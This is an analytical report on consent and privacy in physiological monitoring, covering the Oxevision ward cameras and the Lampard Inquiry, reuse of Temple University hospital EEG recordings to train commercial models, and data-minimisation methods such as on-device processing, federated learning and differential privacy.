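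The ombudsman also found that the monitoring had worsened her anxiety, vulnerability and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925. The trust apologised and said it was changing its consent policies.

The staff who failed to ask Miss B may have been following the rules. The Essex trust, EPUT, said in reply to a freedom of information request that it used the system under "implicit consent from the patient upon admission". Implicit consent is reasonable when a nurse reaches for a patient's wrist and the patient holds it out, because the patient can see what is about to happen. Someone arriving on a ward may not notice the camera or know what it measures. If the hospital is detaining that person, they did not choose to be admitted, so their admission can't imply consent.

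The poor records matter almost as much as the lack of consent. Without a record of when and why staff used the camera, neither Miss B nor the ombudsman could judge whether the monitoring had helped her. A hospital also needs those records to defend its use of the system.

The decision concerns one patient and does not establish that Oxevision is unlawful. But Rachel Harger, a solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, thinks other trusts face a "clear legal risk" if they use the cameras in similar ways. Other patients have described similar treatment. In Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026), a woman called Ellie says she protested against the camera, and that staff told her she had "no choice" and treated her as unreasonably difficult.

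### How other trusts handle consent

The Lampard Inquiry asked several trusts outside Essex how they used Oxevision. The table summarises the written evidence of four of them.

| Trust | Where it installed cameras | Consent rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards, counting one due in June 2026 | Camera stays off until the patient agrees; staff may override the wishes of a patient who lacks capacity, in that patient's best interests | In use |
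| North East London | Bedrooms, seclusion rooms and assessment suites | None needed at first; agreement needed in bedrooms by October 2023 | Ended on most wards, but on by default in seclusion rooms and assessment suites |
| East London | Seclusion areas only, across 13 wards | No standard process for seeking consent; clinicians decide what to do about objections | In use |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and a unit for a single patient | Consent not sought | Ended in 2022 |

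The North East London trust's experience suggests that a policy of asking for consent does not guarantee patients a free choice. The trust's first rules told staff to inform patients but did not require consent. By October 2023 the camera was off by default in bedrooms, and staff needed a patient's agreement or an identified reason to turn it on. The trust reviewed the system in July 2025, before deciding whether to renew its contract for four years. It found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. It also found too little evidence that the cameras achieved their aims, and recommended ending their use in every bedroom.

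The review recommended phasing out the cameras in seclusion rooms and assessment suites as well, but a later paper, in January 2026, recommended keeping them there under tighter oversight. The medical argument for the cameras is strongest in seclusion, since a patient may be heavily sedated and dangerous to approach. Consent is also hardest to obtain there. The East London trust argues that patients in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss consent, and that asking every time could delay safety checks and upset them further.

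That justifies having a procedure for patients who can't decide, but it doesn't justify having no procedure for asking, because some people in seclusion can still understand what the camera does. Oxford Health seeks consent even there. Its policy allows staff to go ahead without consent only if medical staff find that the patient lacks capacity, the patient is refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and the wider clinical team agrees. This seems a better rule because each decision has to rest on facts about the patient, not just on which room they are in.

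### Why a camera needs consent when a night check does not

Supporters of the cameras can fairly ask why they should require consent when nurses already check on sleeping patients through the night, often waking them, without asking them to sign a form. With a camera, nurses could do some of these checks from the office. Oxford Health hoped from the start that Oxevision would help patients sleep and give them more privacy. Its staff and patients later gave generally positive feedback, although a loss of clinical computer systems limited the trust's evaluation.

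A nurse at the door sees a patient for a few seconds and then leaves, whereas the camera measures the patient's vital signs, adds them to their health data and records video that other people may watch later. The patient also can't tell when somebody is looking at the screen. Patients who hate being woken may well prefer the camera, while those who fear surveillance may prefer the nurse, so the hospital has to ask each patient.

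Gooding and colleagues explored these disagreements in a three-hour online workshop in Australia in December 2021. The 16 participants included three people who had used mental health services, seven specialist nurses, two managers and two people from a company that sells patient monitoring technology. The sellers and managers mostly stressed safety. One seller called the technology an "additional layer" of monitoring for times when staff can't be present. A manager said that staff in general intensive care units "don't blink an eye" at monitoring the body, and that psychiatric units had never had the same facility.

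The nurses were more cautious, though interested in whether the monitoring could prevent suicides. One thought it belonged to an "overly restrictive non-therapeutic program". Former and current patients objected most strongly, especially to cameras in bedrooms, and worried about privacy, coercion and stigma. One of them said that no electronic monitor could detect that "my hope was just crushed", and that staff would learn this only by talking and listening.

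The manager's comparison with intensive care is persuasive for a sedated patient whose breathing may fail. It is much weaker for someone who is physically well and in hospital because they are suicidal, since staff can learn little about that person's intentions from a normal pulse. No evidence about safety would have settled the question for some participants, because they did not see privacy and dignity as things to trade for safety.

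The workshop was small, and Australian psychiatric wards had barely begun to consider the technology, so the discussion can't show how common these opinions are or how people feel after months of living or working with a camera. But it helps explain why better safety data alone probably wouldn't end the English dispute.

NSUN also questions favourable feedback from patients, arguing that those who find the cameras reassuring often overestimate or misunderstand what the cameras can do. NSUN is a critic of the technology, and its claim needs testing. But if a patient agrees to the cameras because they believe someone is always watching, they have agreed to something the hospital isn't providing.

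### NHS England's principles

NHS England wrote to mental health trusts about camera monitoring in September 2023 and published guidance, *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, in February 2025. Under the guidance's eight principles, staff should always seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it, and must never apply a technology to everyone on a ward as a "blanket approach". They should explain how the hospital will collect, store and use the data, and record in the care plan why they are using the technology, when they will review it and how the patient can withdraw.

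If a patient lacks capacity, staff should seek consent from someone with legal authority to give it, such as a person with parental responsibility or a court-appointed deputy. If there is no such person, they should follow the formal process for deciding the patient's best interests. They must also reassess capacity when the patient's condition changes and, if the patient has regained it, ask for consent before continuing. This standard makes it hard to justify leaving a camera on by default in every seclusion room, even if monitoring is right for many of the patients there.

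Under the principles, trusts should also assess the evidence before buying the technology and, where it is limited, run a trial with an independent evaluation before a full rollout. They should not use technology to make up for a shortage of staff. Harger likewise wants a clear clinical reason for the filming, and says that "consent is not a cure-all".

The guidance has had some effect. EPUT changed its consent process in April 2025, two months after NHS England published the principles, and the inquiry's lawyer said the change appeared to be a response to them. Stop Oxevision says NHS England has also referred ten trusts to the CQC, after the campaign did its own review. It complains that regulators have spent years passing responsibility to each other while unpaid former patients did the regulators' work. This is one party's account, but if the campaign is right that NHS England knew of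 concerns by April 2021, NHS England took nearly four years to publish the principles.

### The regulator's investigation and the Lampard Inquiry

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has launched an investigation into the company behind Oxevision. Campaigners had asked it to examine whether patients' data is collected, used and stored lawfully, and who has access to it. The findings could affect every trust that uses the cameras, whereas the ombudsman's decision dealt with one patient's treatment. According to NSUN, Stop Oxevision also told the Lampard Inquiry about research, deemed unethical by the Health Research Authority, that used video from the cameras.

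In December 2025, lawyers for bereaved families first asked the inquiry to recommend a halt to the cameras in bedrooms. Its chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, replied that she would seek more evidence before deciding. The inquiry heard from other trusts and from experts in July 2026, and returned to the subject in October. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that Lampard said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety".

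At a hearing on 20 October, Peter Mant KC, who represents more than 70 families, asked her to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. He argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visiting patients. Brenda Campbell KC, who represents other families, wanted its use in bedrooms and on wards to end. LIO says that unmonitored bedrooms expose vulnerable patients to immediate and severe risks, and that the system helps staff save lives. Cozens has accepted, however, that it "may not be suitable for everyone".

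Lampard could reasonably treat ordinary bedrooms and seclusion rooms differently. The weak evidence of benefit and the repeated failures over consent support suspending camera monitoring in ordinary bedrooms. In seclusion rooms, stopping it abruptly could leave some sedated patients with fewer checks on their breathing, unless staff visited more often.

On 23 October 2026, the Lampard Inquiry's *Updates* page showed no interim recommendation, and its newest item was an autumn newsletter. The inquiry had planned to hear closing submissions from the end of November. Any recommendation it makes will not be legally binding, so NHS England and the trusts would decide whether to act on it.

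## Reuse of recordings to train other models

Stop Oxevision's complaint concerned research on bedroom video, but developers often train models on other recordings that hospitals made for patients' care. Some build those models into products unrelated to the patients' illnesses. The best documented source is the Temple University Hospital EEG archive. The university's ethics board approved the archive, but the papers describing it do not mention asking patients for consent. A patient who objects today could probably have their recordings removed from the archive, but not from the copies and models that other people have already made.

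### From a patient's recording to a product

The patient deals only with the hospital, at the start of the process. The hospital stores the recording with the doctor's report. Staff later convert the files to a common format, remove names and other identifiers, and release the files publicly or license them to a company. A developer merges them with recordings from elsewhere and pretrains a model on the combined set. The same developer or another then fine-tunes the model for a product.

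Classroom recordings may go directly to the headband's manufacturer. If its contract with the school allows product development, the company can train models on pupils' data without the data entering a public archive. Outsiders would then find the data much harder to trace.

Hanley and colleagues argue that the need for labels used to protect patients by accident. Recordings labelled for seizures were useful for building seizure detectors and little else, so even vague consent to "future research" led to fairly predictable uses. Foundation models remove that limit. In one of their examples, a team trains and publishes a diagnostic model, and a surveillance firm adapts it to track employees' stress and attention. Neither the patients nor the first team could reasonably have foreseen this use.

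The protection was never complete, because Temple released its recordings with neurologists' reports, which researchers could extract their own labels from. *Deep learning and feature based medication classifications from EEG* describes programs trained using these reports to infer from an EEG which drugs a patient is taking.

### How Temple built its archive

*The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus* (Obeid and Picone, 2016) describes how a team copied old recordings from more than 1,500 CD-ROMs. The team matched each recording to its report, removed identifiers using software and manual checks, and replaced medical record numbers with random codes, keeping the key offline. The first full release held 16,986 recording sessions from 10,874 people, from babies to patients over 90. It cost less than $100,000 in direct charges, or about nine dollars a patient, and US government agencies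 were among the funders.

Veloso, McHugh and colleagues report in *Big Data Resources for EEGs* that the archive soon covered more than 14,000 patients. It is much broader than the set of seizure recordings from the early 2000s that Hanley and colleagues describe. Ferrell, von Weltin and colleagues report in *Open Source Resources to Advance EEG Research* that the team had collected every EEG done at the hospital for six years, on top of older records. The current release runs from 2002 to 2017, and seizures make up a tiny fraction of it.

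The recordings may not have been fully de-identified. Obeid and Picone write that they removed 18 identifiers to meet the HIPAA privacy rule, whose Safe Harbor list includes exact dates of care, but the folder names in their release contained the date of each recording. *The Temple University Hospital Seizure Detection Corpus* (2018) also lists the day, month and year among the details supplied with each file. Neither paper mentions altering the dates. If the dates were real, anyone who knew when a relative had an EEG at Temple could have narrowed it down to the three to seven sessions recorded on a typical day, and age and sex would often have been enough to identify the relative's session.

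Access has become stricter. In 2016 a user needed only a valid email address. In 2018, when more than 1,200 sites were using the archive, Ferrell and colleagues advertised that it required no licence or data-sharing agreement. The Neural Engineering Data Consortium (2025), the Temple group that distributes the data, now requires a signed form and an institutional email address, and its staff review each application. Users must cite the source and delete the files when they finish, and they may not share the data, try to re-identify anyone, or use the data maliciously. The group has also stopped distributing the neurologists' reports, though it will search them for users, and it can't recall the copies that earlier users downloaded.

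Companies may also use the data, which the project's page, *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources*, offers for "both research and commercialization purposes". Developers have pretrained many models on the data, including *CEReBrO* (2025), which used over 20,000 hours of recordings, and the model in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026).

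### What the patients were told

Obeid and Picone report full approval from Temple's institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people. They do not mention patients' consent or whether the board waived it. US rules allow a waiver if the research poses minimal risk and researchers could not practicably do it otherwise. A waiver on those grounds would be reasonable for a 2002 recording from an old CD-ROM, since the patient may have moved or died. It would be harder to justify for patients tested after the project began, because staff saw each of them in person and could have told them about the research.

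An ethics board may approve an archive of recordings years before anyone trains a brain foundation model on it, and may never review the new use. In *Get a New Perspective on EEG*, for example, researchers considered further approval unnecessary because there was "no way of tracing the data back to the subjects". That claim is too strong, because someone who has a named recording of a patient may be able to match it to that patient's data in the archive.

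Asking patients for consent does not solve the problem if the request is narrow. *A meta-learning method with reduced data requirements* used Temple's recordings and a smaller set from Siena, Italy, to develop models for wearable devices. The Siena patients had signed a consent form on admission, but it covered video recording and "possible scientific divulgation", which a patient could easily have taken to mean a journal article.

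### Emotiv and the market for brain data

Emotiv sells EEG headsets for wellness and market research. In *EEGM2*, its researchers Hong, Mackellar and Ghane (2025) developed a model compact enough to run on such devices. They used recordings from 2,383 Temple patients and five Emotiv datasets, three of them private, with 164 participants in total. The Emotiv tasks included detecting attention, mental workload and distracted driving.

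Hanley and colleagues cite the work of Hong and colleagues as a case of a company training a foundation model on Temple's data as well as its own. That is roughly right, but Hong and colleagues describe pretraining on one dataset at a time rather than on a merged pool. When they pretrained on the driving data and fine-tuned on four other Emotiv datasets, average accuracy rose by 2.75 percentage points compared with no pretraining. It rose by 5.61 points when they pretrained and fine-tuned on the same dataset.

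Hospital data can also be a poor match for consumer products. *EEG Foundation Models for BCI Learn Diverse Features of Electrophysiology* (2025) describes a model that was pretrained on Temple's archive but did not beat existing programs at controlling devices with brain signals, possibly because hospital recordings lack the relevant patterns. Companies therefore have a good reason to collect recordings from their own customers.

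Consumer companies' terms often allow them to reuse recordings to train other models. The Neurorights Foundation (2024), which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, examined the policies of 30 consumer companies and found only one that meaningfully restricted how it could use or sell the data. Hanley and colleagues add that many such companies reserve broad rights to share de-identified data, and some can keep it after a customer deletes their account.

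In *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, Emotiv's chief executive, Le, says users built the world's largest EEG dataset by choosing to share their data. Emotiv promises on its help page, *How is my data stored and used?*, not to sell community data without explicit permission. Neurosity's privacy policy describes a programme in which outside parties may use customers' de-identified data for brain research or to improve products. Customers have to opt in, which is better than including them by default without making that clear.

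Some firms now sell the recordings themselves. Hanley and colleagues describe "Brain-Data-as-a-Service", in which a provider standardises neural data and licenses it to model developers, and cite the start-up brain.space as an early example. They expect more device makers to follow, because selling data could bring steadier income than selling headsets. A school or clinic that buys a cheap headset should therefore check whether the seller expects to make money from the recordings.

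### The Chilean ruling against Emotiv

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the change, later bought an Emotiv Insight headset. Emotiv stored his brain recordings in its cloud, and his free account did not let him export them. He sued, objecting among other things that the company could keep his data for research even after he closed the account. Emotiv answered that it had explained its terms, obtained his consent and anonymised the data.

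A lower court rejected Girardi's claim, but on 9 August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him unanimously. It held that a company needed a customer's specific consent to use their data for research, even if it anonymised the data, and that acceptance of general terms was not enough. It ordered Emotiv to delete all cloud data from Girardi's use of the headset and told Chile's health and customs authorities to examine the device.

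The ruling covered one customer's records and did not order Emotiv to delete or retrain any model. It also exposes a weakness in the company's defence, because Emotiv had to be able to identify Girardi's recordings to delete them, and data that a company can still link to a customer is not fully anonymous. In *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation*, Emotiv promises both to de-identify all EEG data and to handle requests for deletion. It can delete a customer's recordings only while it can still link them to that customer, so customers need to know how long Emotiv keeps that link.

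### What withdrawal can achieve after training

Deleting the record is the easiest option. Temple could use its offline key to find a patient's files and leave them out of the next release. But the access form requires users to delete data only when they finish with it, not when a patient withdraws. The sample download command on Temple's site adds and updates files without removing old ones, so a deleted recording would stay on users' disks unless someone told them to delete it.

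**Retraining without the person's data** is the only sure way to remove their influence from a model. This can cost many millions of dollars for large language models, but EEG models are much smaller. Hong and colleagues made 500 passes through their Temple data at about 300 seconds each, or about 42 hours on one graphics chip. Even BrainWave's pretraining cost only about a thousand dollars, so its developers could retrain once a month to handle that month's withdrawals for roughly $12,000 a year. Fine-tuning and testing again would cost more, especially for a medical product. Developers can also split the data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only one model, but each model then learns from less data.

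**Approximate unlearning** adjusts a finished model to weaken the influence of particular records. One method briefly trains the model to do worse on those records, then repairs any damage using the remaining data. Approximate unlearning is much faster than retraining, but it is hard to prove it worked. Developers usually check with a membership inference attack, and a failed attack may only mean the attack was weak. Researchers have tested unlearning mostly on images and text, and there is no well-known case of a company using it to remove someone from a commercial EEG or heart model.

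An order to delete the whole model is the harshest remedy for a company. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum, which had also kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, destroy face-recognition models built from users' pictures. In 2022 the commission ordered the former Weight Watchers company to delete models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The Kurbo case comes closest to physiological monitoring, but its data covered weight, food and exercise, not continuous sensor recordings.

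Withdrawal also protects a person less than they may expect. A model trained on 14,000 other patients will work almost as well without that person's data, and it can still be used to infer information about them from any new recording. Removing their data respects a wish not to contribute and reduces the risk that someone detects that they took part. Preventing the inferences would require limits on how people use the model.

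### Shared archives and strict consent

The case for reuse is strong in medicine. Before Temple's release, widely used public EEG collections covered only 22 or 109 people. Obeid and Picone argue that untidy hospital recordings are especially valuable, because a program has to work despite badly placed electrodes and different equipment. Large archives matter most for rare diseases, because no single hospital has enough cases. *Global brain research in the era of national data sovereignty* (2026) warns that uncoordinated restrictions on sharing could slow research and leave some populations out.

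Strict consent requirements can also bias the data. Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that a Canadian stroke registry that required consent enrolled at most about half of eligible patients. About 7% of those enrolled died in hospital, compared with 22% of the others. An EEG archive with the same bias would lack many of the unconscious patients for whom seizure detection matters most. But the share of patients missing depends on how staff ask for consent. At the Mayo Clinic, where staff asked during registration, only about 4% of patients refused or had no recorded consent.

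Reuse can also betray the people who contributed. Hanley and colleagues cite the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave blood in the 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists also used the blood to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University paid $700,000 to settle the dispute in 2010 and returned the samples. Without that settlement, the tribe would probably have decided never to take part in research again.

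US patients generally don't own their tissue once doctors have removed it, and Hanley and colleagues see no clear ownership right in brain data either. They are wary of paying individuals for their data, because poor people might feel pressured to sell data they would rather keep private. The payments would also be small. If a company shared 1% of $10 million in sales among 14,000 patients, each would get about $7. Cheaper access for the hospitals that supplied the data would probably be worth more.

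### Testing the proposed safeguards on Temple

Hanley and colleagues propose safeguards that developers and archives could adopt now. The table compares the main ones with Temple's published practice.

| Proposed safeguard | Temple's archive |
|---|---|
| Tell new patients about general-purpose training and commercial use | Published accounts do not mention it |
| Check old consent terms, and avoid data collected without this use in mind unless there is new authorisation or a robust justification | Papers report ethics approval but no consent terms |
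| When merging datasets, follow the strictest terms | Temple's own terms allow commercial use |
| Test for leaks, and control access where risks are unclear | Signed form forbids re-identification, but does not require tests |
| Offer different levels of access | One form for all users, with reports now withheld |
| Document who is in the data | Age, sex and type of hospital unit, but not race or income |
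| Return benefits to the source of the data | Users must acknowledge the source |

The rule on old consent terms would have the largest effect. If applied strictly, it would bar developers from using the field's main training set until Temple explained its basis for using the recordings. But a developer could avoid the rule by offering a "robust justification", which Hanley and colleagues do not define. Almost any company could claim that its model might one day help diagnose disease. An independent committee would have to judge such claims, and it should treat an epilepsy detector differently from an attention monitor for offices.

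The strictest-terms rule helps only if at least one dataset has strict terms. If a company merged Temple's data with its own customers' recordings, the terms of both might allow almost anything. Temple's form bars users from passing on the data but does not mention models trained on it, so it is unclear whether users may publish such models. Temple could tighten its access terms without closing the archive. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*, for restricted medical datasets, requires users to keep the data secure and report anything that might identify a patient, neither of which Temple's form requires.

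Hanley and colleagues warn that hospital datasets tend to overrepresent affluent, insured and White patients. Temple serves a poor part of Philadelphia and may be an exception, but its papers don't include enough detail for developers to check. If it is, some of the city's poorest patients have supplied free training data for headsets they are unlikely to buy.

Temple could fix much of this without withdrawing the archive. It could publish the terms of its ethics approval, tell new patients about commercial training and let them opt out, and require users to delete recordings when a patient withdraws. Contacting everyone recorded since 2002 would be impractical, but Temple could easily post a public notice and give people a working way to object.

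## Collecting and keeping less data

Nobody can leak, sell or reuse a recording that a school or hospital never made. Collecting less is therefore safer than relying on promises about what happens to the data later, but it is easy to do badly. When researchers reduced pictures of people's eyes to eight numbers each, a program could still identify the person more than 90% of the time. Adding random noise can mathematically guarantee privacy, but it works tolerably for a class average published once and very badly for one published every minute.

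### What data minimisation requires

UK and EU law require personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. A second rule, purpose limitation, bars organisations from later using the data for an incompatible purpose, though the law treats research and statistics as compatible. *A guide to the data protection principles*, from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), contains the full wording.

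An organisation has to state its purpose before it can say what data is necessary. "Improving learning" would justify almost any sensor, whereas "telling the teacher when most of the class is lost" would not justify a record of each pupil. The data must also be "adequate" for the purpose, which sets a lower limit on collection. A ward that checked blood oxygen only every four hours to collect less data would miss most of the episodes it was looking for.

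According to the ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, organisations must not collect personal data on the off-chance that it will be useful, and finding a use for it later doesn't justify having collected it. This rules out keeping raw recordings in case a better model comes along. For children's services, the ICO's *Data minimisation* checklist calls for assessing separately what data each part of the service needs and for how long. Hindennach and colleagues ask eye-tracking researchers which data they generate but don't need, and schools could ask the same question.

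The table gives possible answers for a surgical ward and for a school that has decided to try wristbands.

| Design question | Ward, to catch patients getting worse | School, to see which lessons lose the class |
|---|---|---|
| Which signal? | Oxygen, pulse and breathing | Pulse only |
| How often? | Every 15 seconds | One value per lesson |
| For how long? | Until the risk has passed | A few trial lessons |
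| In what detail? | Rates, without the waveform | Class average, without individual scores |
| Stored where? | The hospital's own record | The school's computer |
| Seen by whom? | Staff treating the patient | The teacher of that lesson |

### Fewer sensors and less detail

Leaving out a sensor is the most reliable step, because it prevents every inference that depends on that sensor's signal alone. Replacing a sensor can also help. A hospital could detect whether a patient has left the bed with a depth sensor, which captures a rough silhouette, instead of a video camera. Oliveira and colleagues note that people tend to prefer such silhouettes to ordinary video.

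Recording less often leaves out whatever happens between readings. If a research wristband kept one heart rate value a minute instead of 64 pulse readings a second, six hours would produce 360 values rather than about 1.4 million. Nobody could recover the shape of the pulse wave or the timing of single beats from those values. But they would still show roughly when the wearer slept or exercised, and might be enough to link the record to data from the same person's smartwatch.

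Lowering the resolution of images may do nothing to hide people's identities. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) used pictures of the eyes of 36 people, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. After training on 75 labelled pictures of each person, a program identified the right person in 97.7% of new pictures. A different program, using pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, was right 97.5% of the time. When they simulated a camera without a lens, whose output means nothing to a human viewer, the program was still right 96.7% of the time.

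These figures probably overstate the risk over longer periods. Each person's pictures came from a single sequence, and six numbers describing only the position and brightness of the picture identified people 95.5% of the time. The program may have relied on how the headset sat that day as much as on the eye itself.

### Processing on the device

A program on the wristband, headset or school computer can analyse the signal and send only the result. The manufacturer's cloud then stores no recordings, so a breach there exposes less. Computing power is less of an obstacle than it used to be. SetEasy, the system that assigns classroom seats, ran on an ordinary teaching computer with a consumer graphics card.

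Processing data on the device doesn't stop the system from inferring things about the wearer. If a headband calculates that a pupil isn't concentrating and sends the score to her teacher, she loses as much privacy as if a distant server had done the calculation. Even when the data stays on the user's device, the ICO considers the company behind the model a controller, and so legally responsible for the use of personal data, to the extent that the company decides how and why that data is used.

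When data has to leave the building, encryption can limit what the recipient learns. *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026) describes a way to compare scanpaths, the routes that people's eyes take across a page or picture. Garbled circuits let two parties calculate a joint result from scrambled inputs without seeing each other's data. A reading specialist could in principle compare a pupil's scanpath with reference examples without seeing it. The specialist would still learn the result, which may be the most sensitive part.

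### Keeping features instead of the raw signal

Features take up far less space than recordings. The SetEasy wristband produces about 454,000 values in a 45-minute lesson, and the system reduces these, together with the camera and room data, to 62 values. The privacy gained depends on which features remain, as Vimalkanth and Mitra found when they gave their program less and less information.

| What the program received | Right person identified |
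|---|---|
| Picture of the eye | 97.7% |
| Summary of the lensless image in 192 numbers | 94.3% |
| The same summary cut to eight numbers | 93.2% |
| Direction of gaze | 72.6% |
| Direction of gaze, rounded to one of 128 zones | 38.1% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 2.8% |

Rounding raised the average error in gaze direction only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees. At 60 centimetres from a screen, either error amounts to more than seven centimetres, which is too large for a tutoring program to determine which word a pupil was reading. The system also has to discard the difference between the exact and rounded directions. If it kept that difference, perhaps for calibration, those data alone would identify the right person 62.1% of the time.

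Deleting values that a model doesn't need protects privacy less than it might seem to. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, removed values from several datasets while trying to keep the models trained on them accurate. With images of handwritten digits, most methods could delete about 80% of the values, yet an attacker who held the originals could still match nearly every record. When the researchers also favoured deleting the most distinctive features, the risk of matching fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. Physiological records differ from images of digits, but they also contain many related measurements, so a school shouldn't assume that deleting some of them makes a record anonymous.

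### The SetEasy safeguards

Xie and colleagues report that the 23 pupils in the study and their guardians gave written consent. School computers analysed the video and wristband data offline, deleted it immediately and never wrote the raw data to disk. The school kept only de-identified weekly features and seat scores, filed under random ten-digit identifiers. If the system worked as described, it was much better than sending children's recordings to a company.

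Other parts of the description are hard to reconcile with this. Devices upload data to a folder after each lesson, and a weekly program combines the wristband logs with the other data in a database. A school considering such a system should ask the supplier to run a lesson and then show what is on the disk.

The random identifiers offer little protection inside the school, because the camera software links each one to a seat and the teacher knows who sits there. The published results list some pupils' codes and seat numbers with counts of their yawns and episodes of sleeping, so a classmate who remembered the seating plan could identify those pupils.

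Many inferences are still possible even if the school keeps only the features. Over a term, a model could use the heartbeat, skin conductance and dozing figures to look for stress or poor sleep. The main benefit of deleting the raw signal is that the model cannot later search the original pulse wave for something nobody had thought to calculate at the time.

The stated safeguards for video and wristband data don't mention the questionnaires. After every lesson, pupils rated statements such as "I pretended to participate in class but actually not," and a teacher could learn more from a pupil's answer to that than from their heart rate.

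The questionnaires may also make the sensors unnecessary. SetEasy's model predicts pupils' answers to five questions, but the pupils had already answered them, so the school could have planned the seating from those answers alone. Pupils would tire of a questionnaire after every lesson, but one a week might be enough for a weekly seating plan. Xie and colleagues found that adding data on behaviour improved on a model that used only physiological and room data, but they report no test without the wristband. A school would need that comparison to justify using the wristband.

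### Deleting data sooner

The seating calculation uses predictions from the previous two weeks, and the model's weekly update uses the last seven days of data, so the school has no obvious reason to keep anything for longer than two weeks. The ICO applies the same reasoning to a model that uses only the last 12 months of data, and adds that organisations should delete temporary copies once they are no longer needed. In its *Data minimisation* checklist, the ICO also asks AI developers to justify in detail what they keep at each stage before launch.

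Deleting data early is the best protection against what future models could infer from it, but it does not undo an inference that a teacher has already read or remove a person's influence from a model already trained on their data.

Hospitals have better reasons than schools do to keep records, because later doctors rely on them and patients such as Miss B may need them to support a complaint. A hospital could keep the pulse rates, the alerts and a record of how staff responded, and delete the video or waveform after a fixed period unless someone has asked for an investigation.

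### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several schools or hospitals train a model together without pooling their recordings. A central server sends the same model to each site. Each site trains its copy on its own data and returns the adjusted weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server averages these, giving more influence to sites with more data, and sends out the new version for another round. If one hospital has 200 recordings and another has 100, the first hospital's weights count for two-thirds of the average and the second's for one-third.

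Federated learning removes the need for a central archive that someone could steal or sell. But the model updates each site sends back still depend on its data, and the ICO warns that they can reveal personal information, especially if the model is complex. The finished model is also open to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. Each school or hospital also still holds its own recordings.

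In 2025, Rehman and colleagues tried to hide pupils' identities in eye-tracking data using federated learning. The nine pupils, aged 9 to 14, had neurodevelopmental disorders and attended a special school in Romania. The researchers replaced the pupils' names with pseudonyms such as "olaf135", kept the key behind an administrator's password, and trained a model over five rounds with the data divided between two clients. They report an accuracy of 99.4% and conclude that the system prevents anyone from tracing the pupils.

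The accuracy figure is evidence of a privacy risk, because the model's task was to identify individual pupils. It does this almost perfectly, although it outputs their dummy names. Someone with a recording of a known pupil could run it through the model and learn that pupil's dummy name without the password. A school that wants help with diagnosis has no reason to train a model to recognise individuals.

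The diagnostic results are also doubtful. A program distinguished moderate intellectual disability from developmental delay with 99.3% accuracy, but the same nine children appeared in both the training and test data, which probably inflated the figure.

### Adding noise to eye-tracking data

Aziz and Komogortsev (2025) had more success in *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a model that compresses a signal and then rebuilds it, losing some detail. Theirs adds random noise to the compressed version of a short piece of an eye-movement recording, then rebuilds a plausible signal. They tested the method fairly by retraining a leading identification program on the altered recordings, as a real attacker would, and then testing it on 105 people.

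To check whether the data was still useful, they had another program predict where each person would look 60 milliseconds later, as virtual reality headsets need to do.

| Version of the recording | Right person identified | Equal error rate | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 9.4% | 1.82° |
| Compressed and rebuilt | 34.3% | 23.8% | 1.17° |
| With some noise | 14.3% | 30.8% | 1.33° |
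| With more noise | 10.5% | 38.9% | 1.41° |
| Guessing | 1.0% | 50% | |

Most of the protection came from the compression. Predictions even improved on average, partly because the program made fewer large errors when the eyes were moving fast. A headset that only needs to know roughly where someone will look next can therefore gain this privacy with almost no loss in performance.

The method would probably harm a reading test more. Its strongest setting moves gaze positions by about one degree, or one centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away, and blurs brief pauses and small movements. Those details may distinguish a child with dyslexia. The method also doesn't change the timing of eye movements, which may be why people could still be identified at 11 times the rate of guessing. It doesn't guarantee privacy, so a better identification program might undo some of the protection.

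### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can change what a program publishes, however clever the attacker is. Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, state the standard definition. A program M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible outputs,

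Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here, an entry can be all of one pupil's data in the dataset. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, one pupil's data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. If a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular pupil's heart was racing, the published result can raise that to at most 73%. The guarantee also covers models trained this way. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders as members of the training data could correctly flag at most 2.7% of the real members.

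Delta (δ) allows for a chance of failure and needs to be tiny. Harrison and Leeman point out that a program could publish the raw data of one person chosen at random and still meet the definition with δ equal to one divided by the number of people. In a class of 30, that δ is about 0.033.

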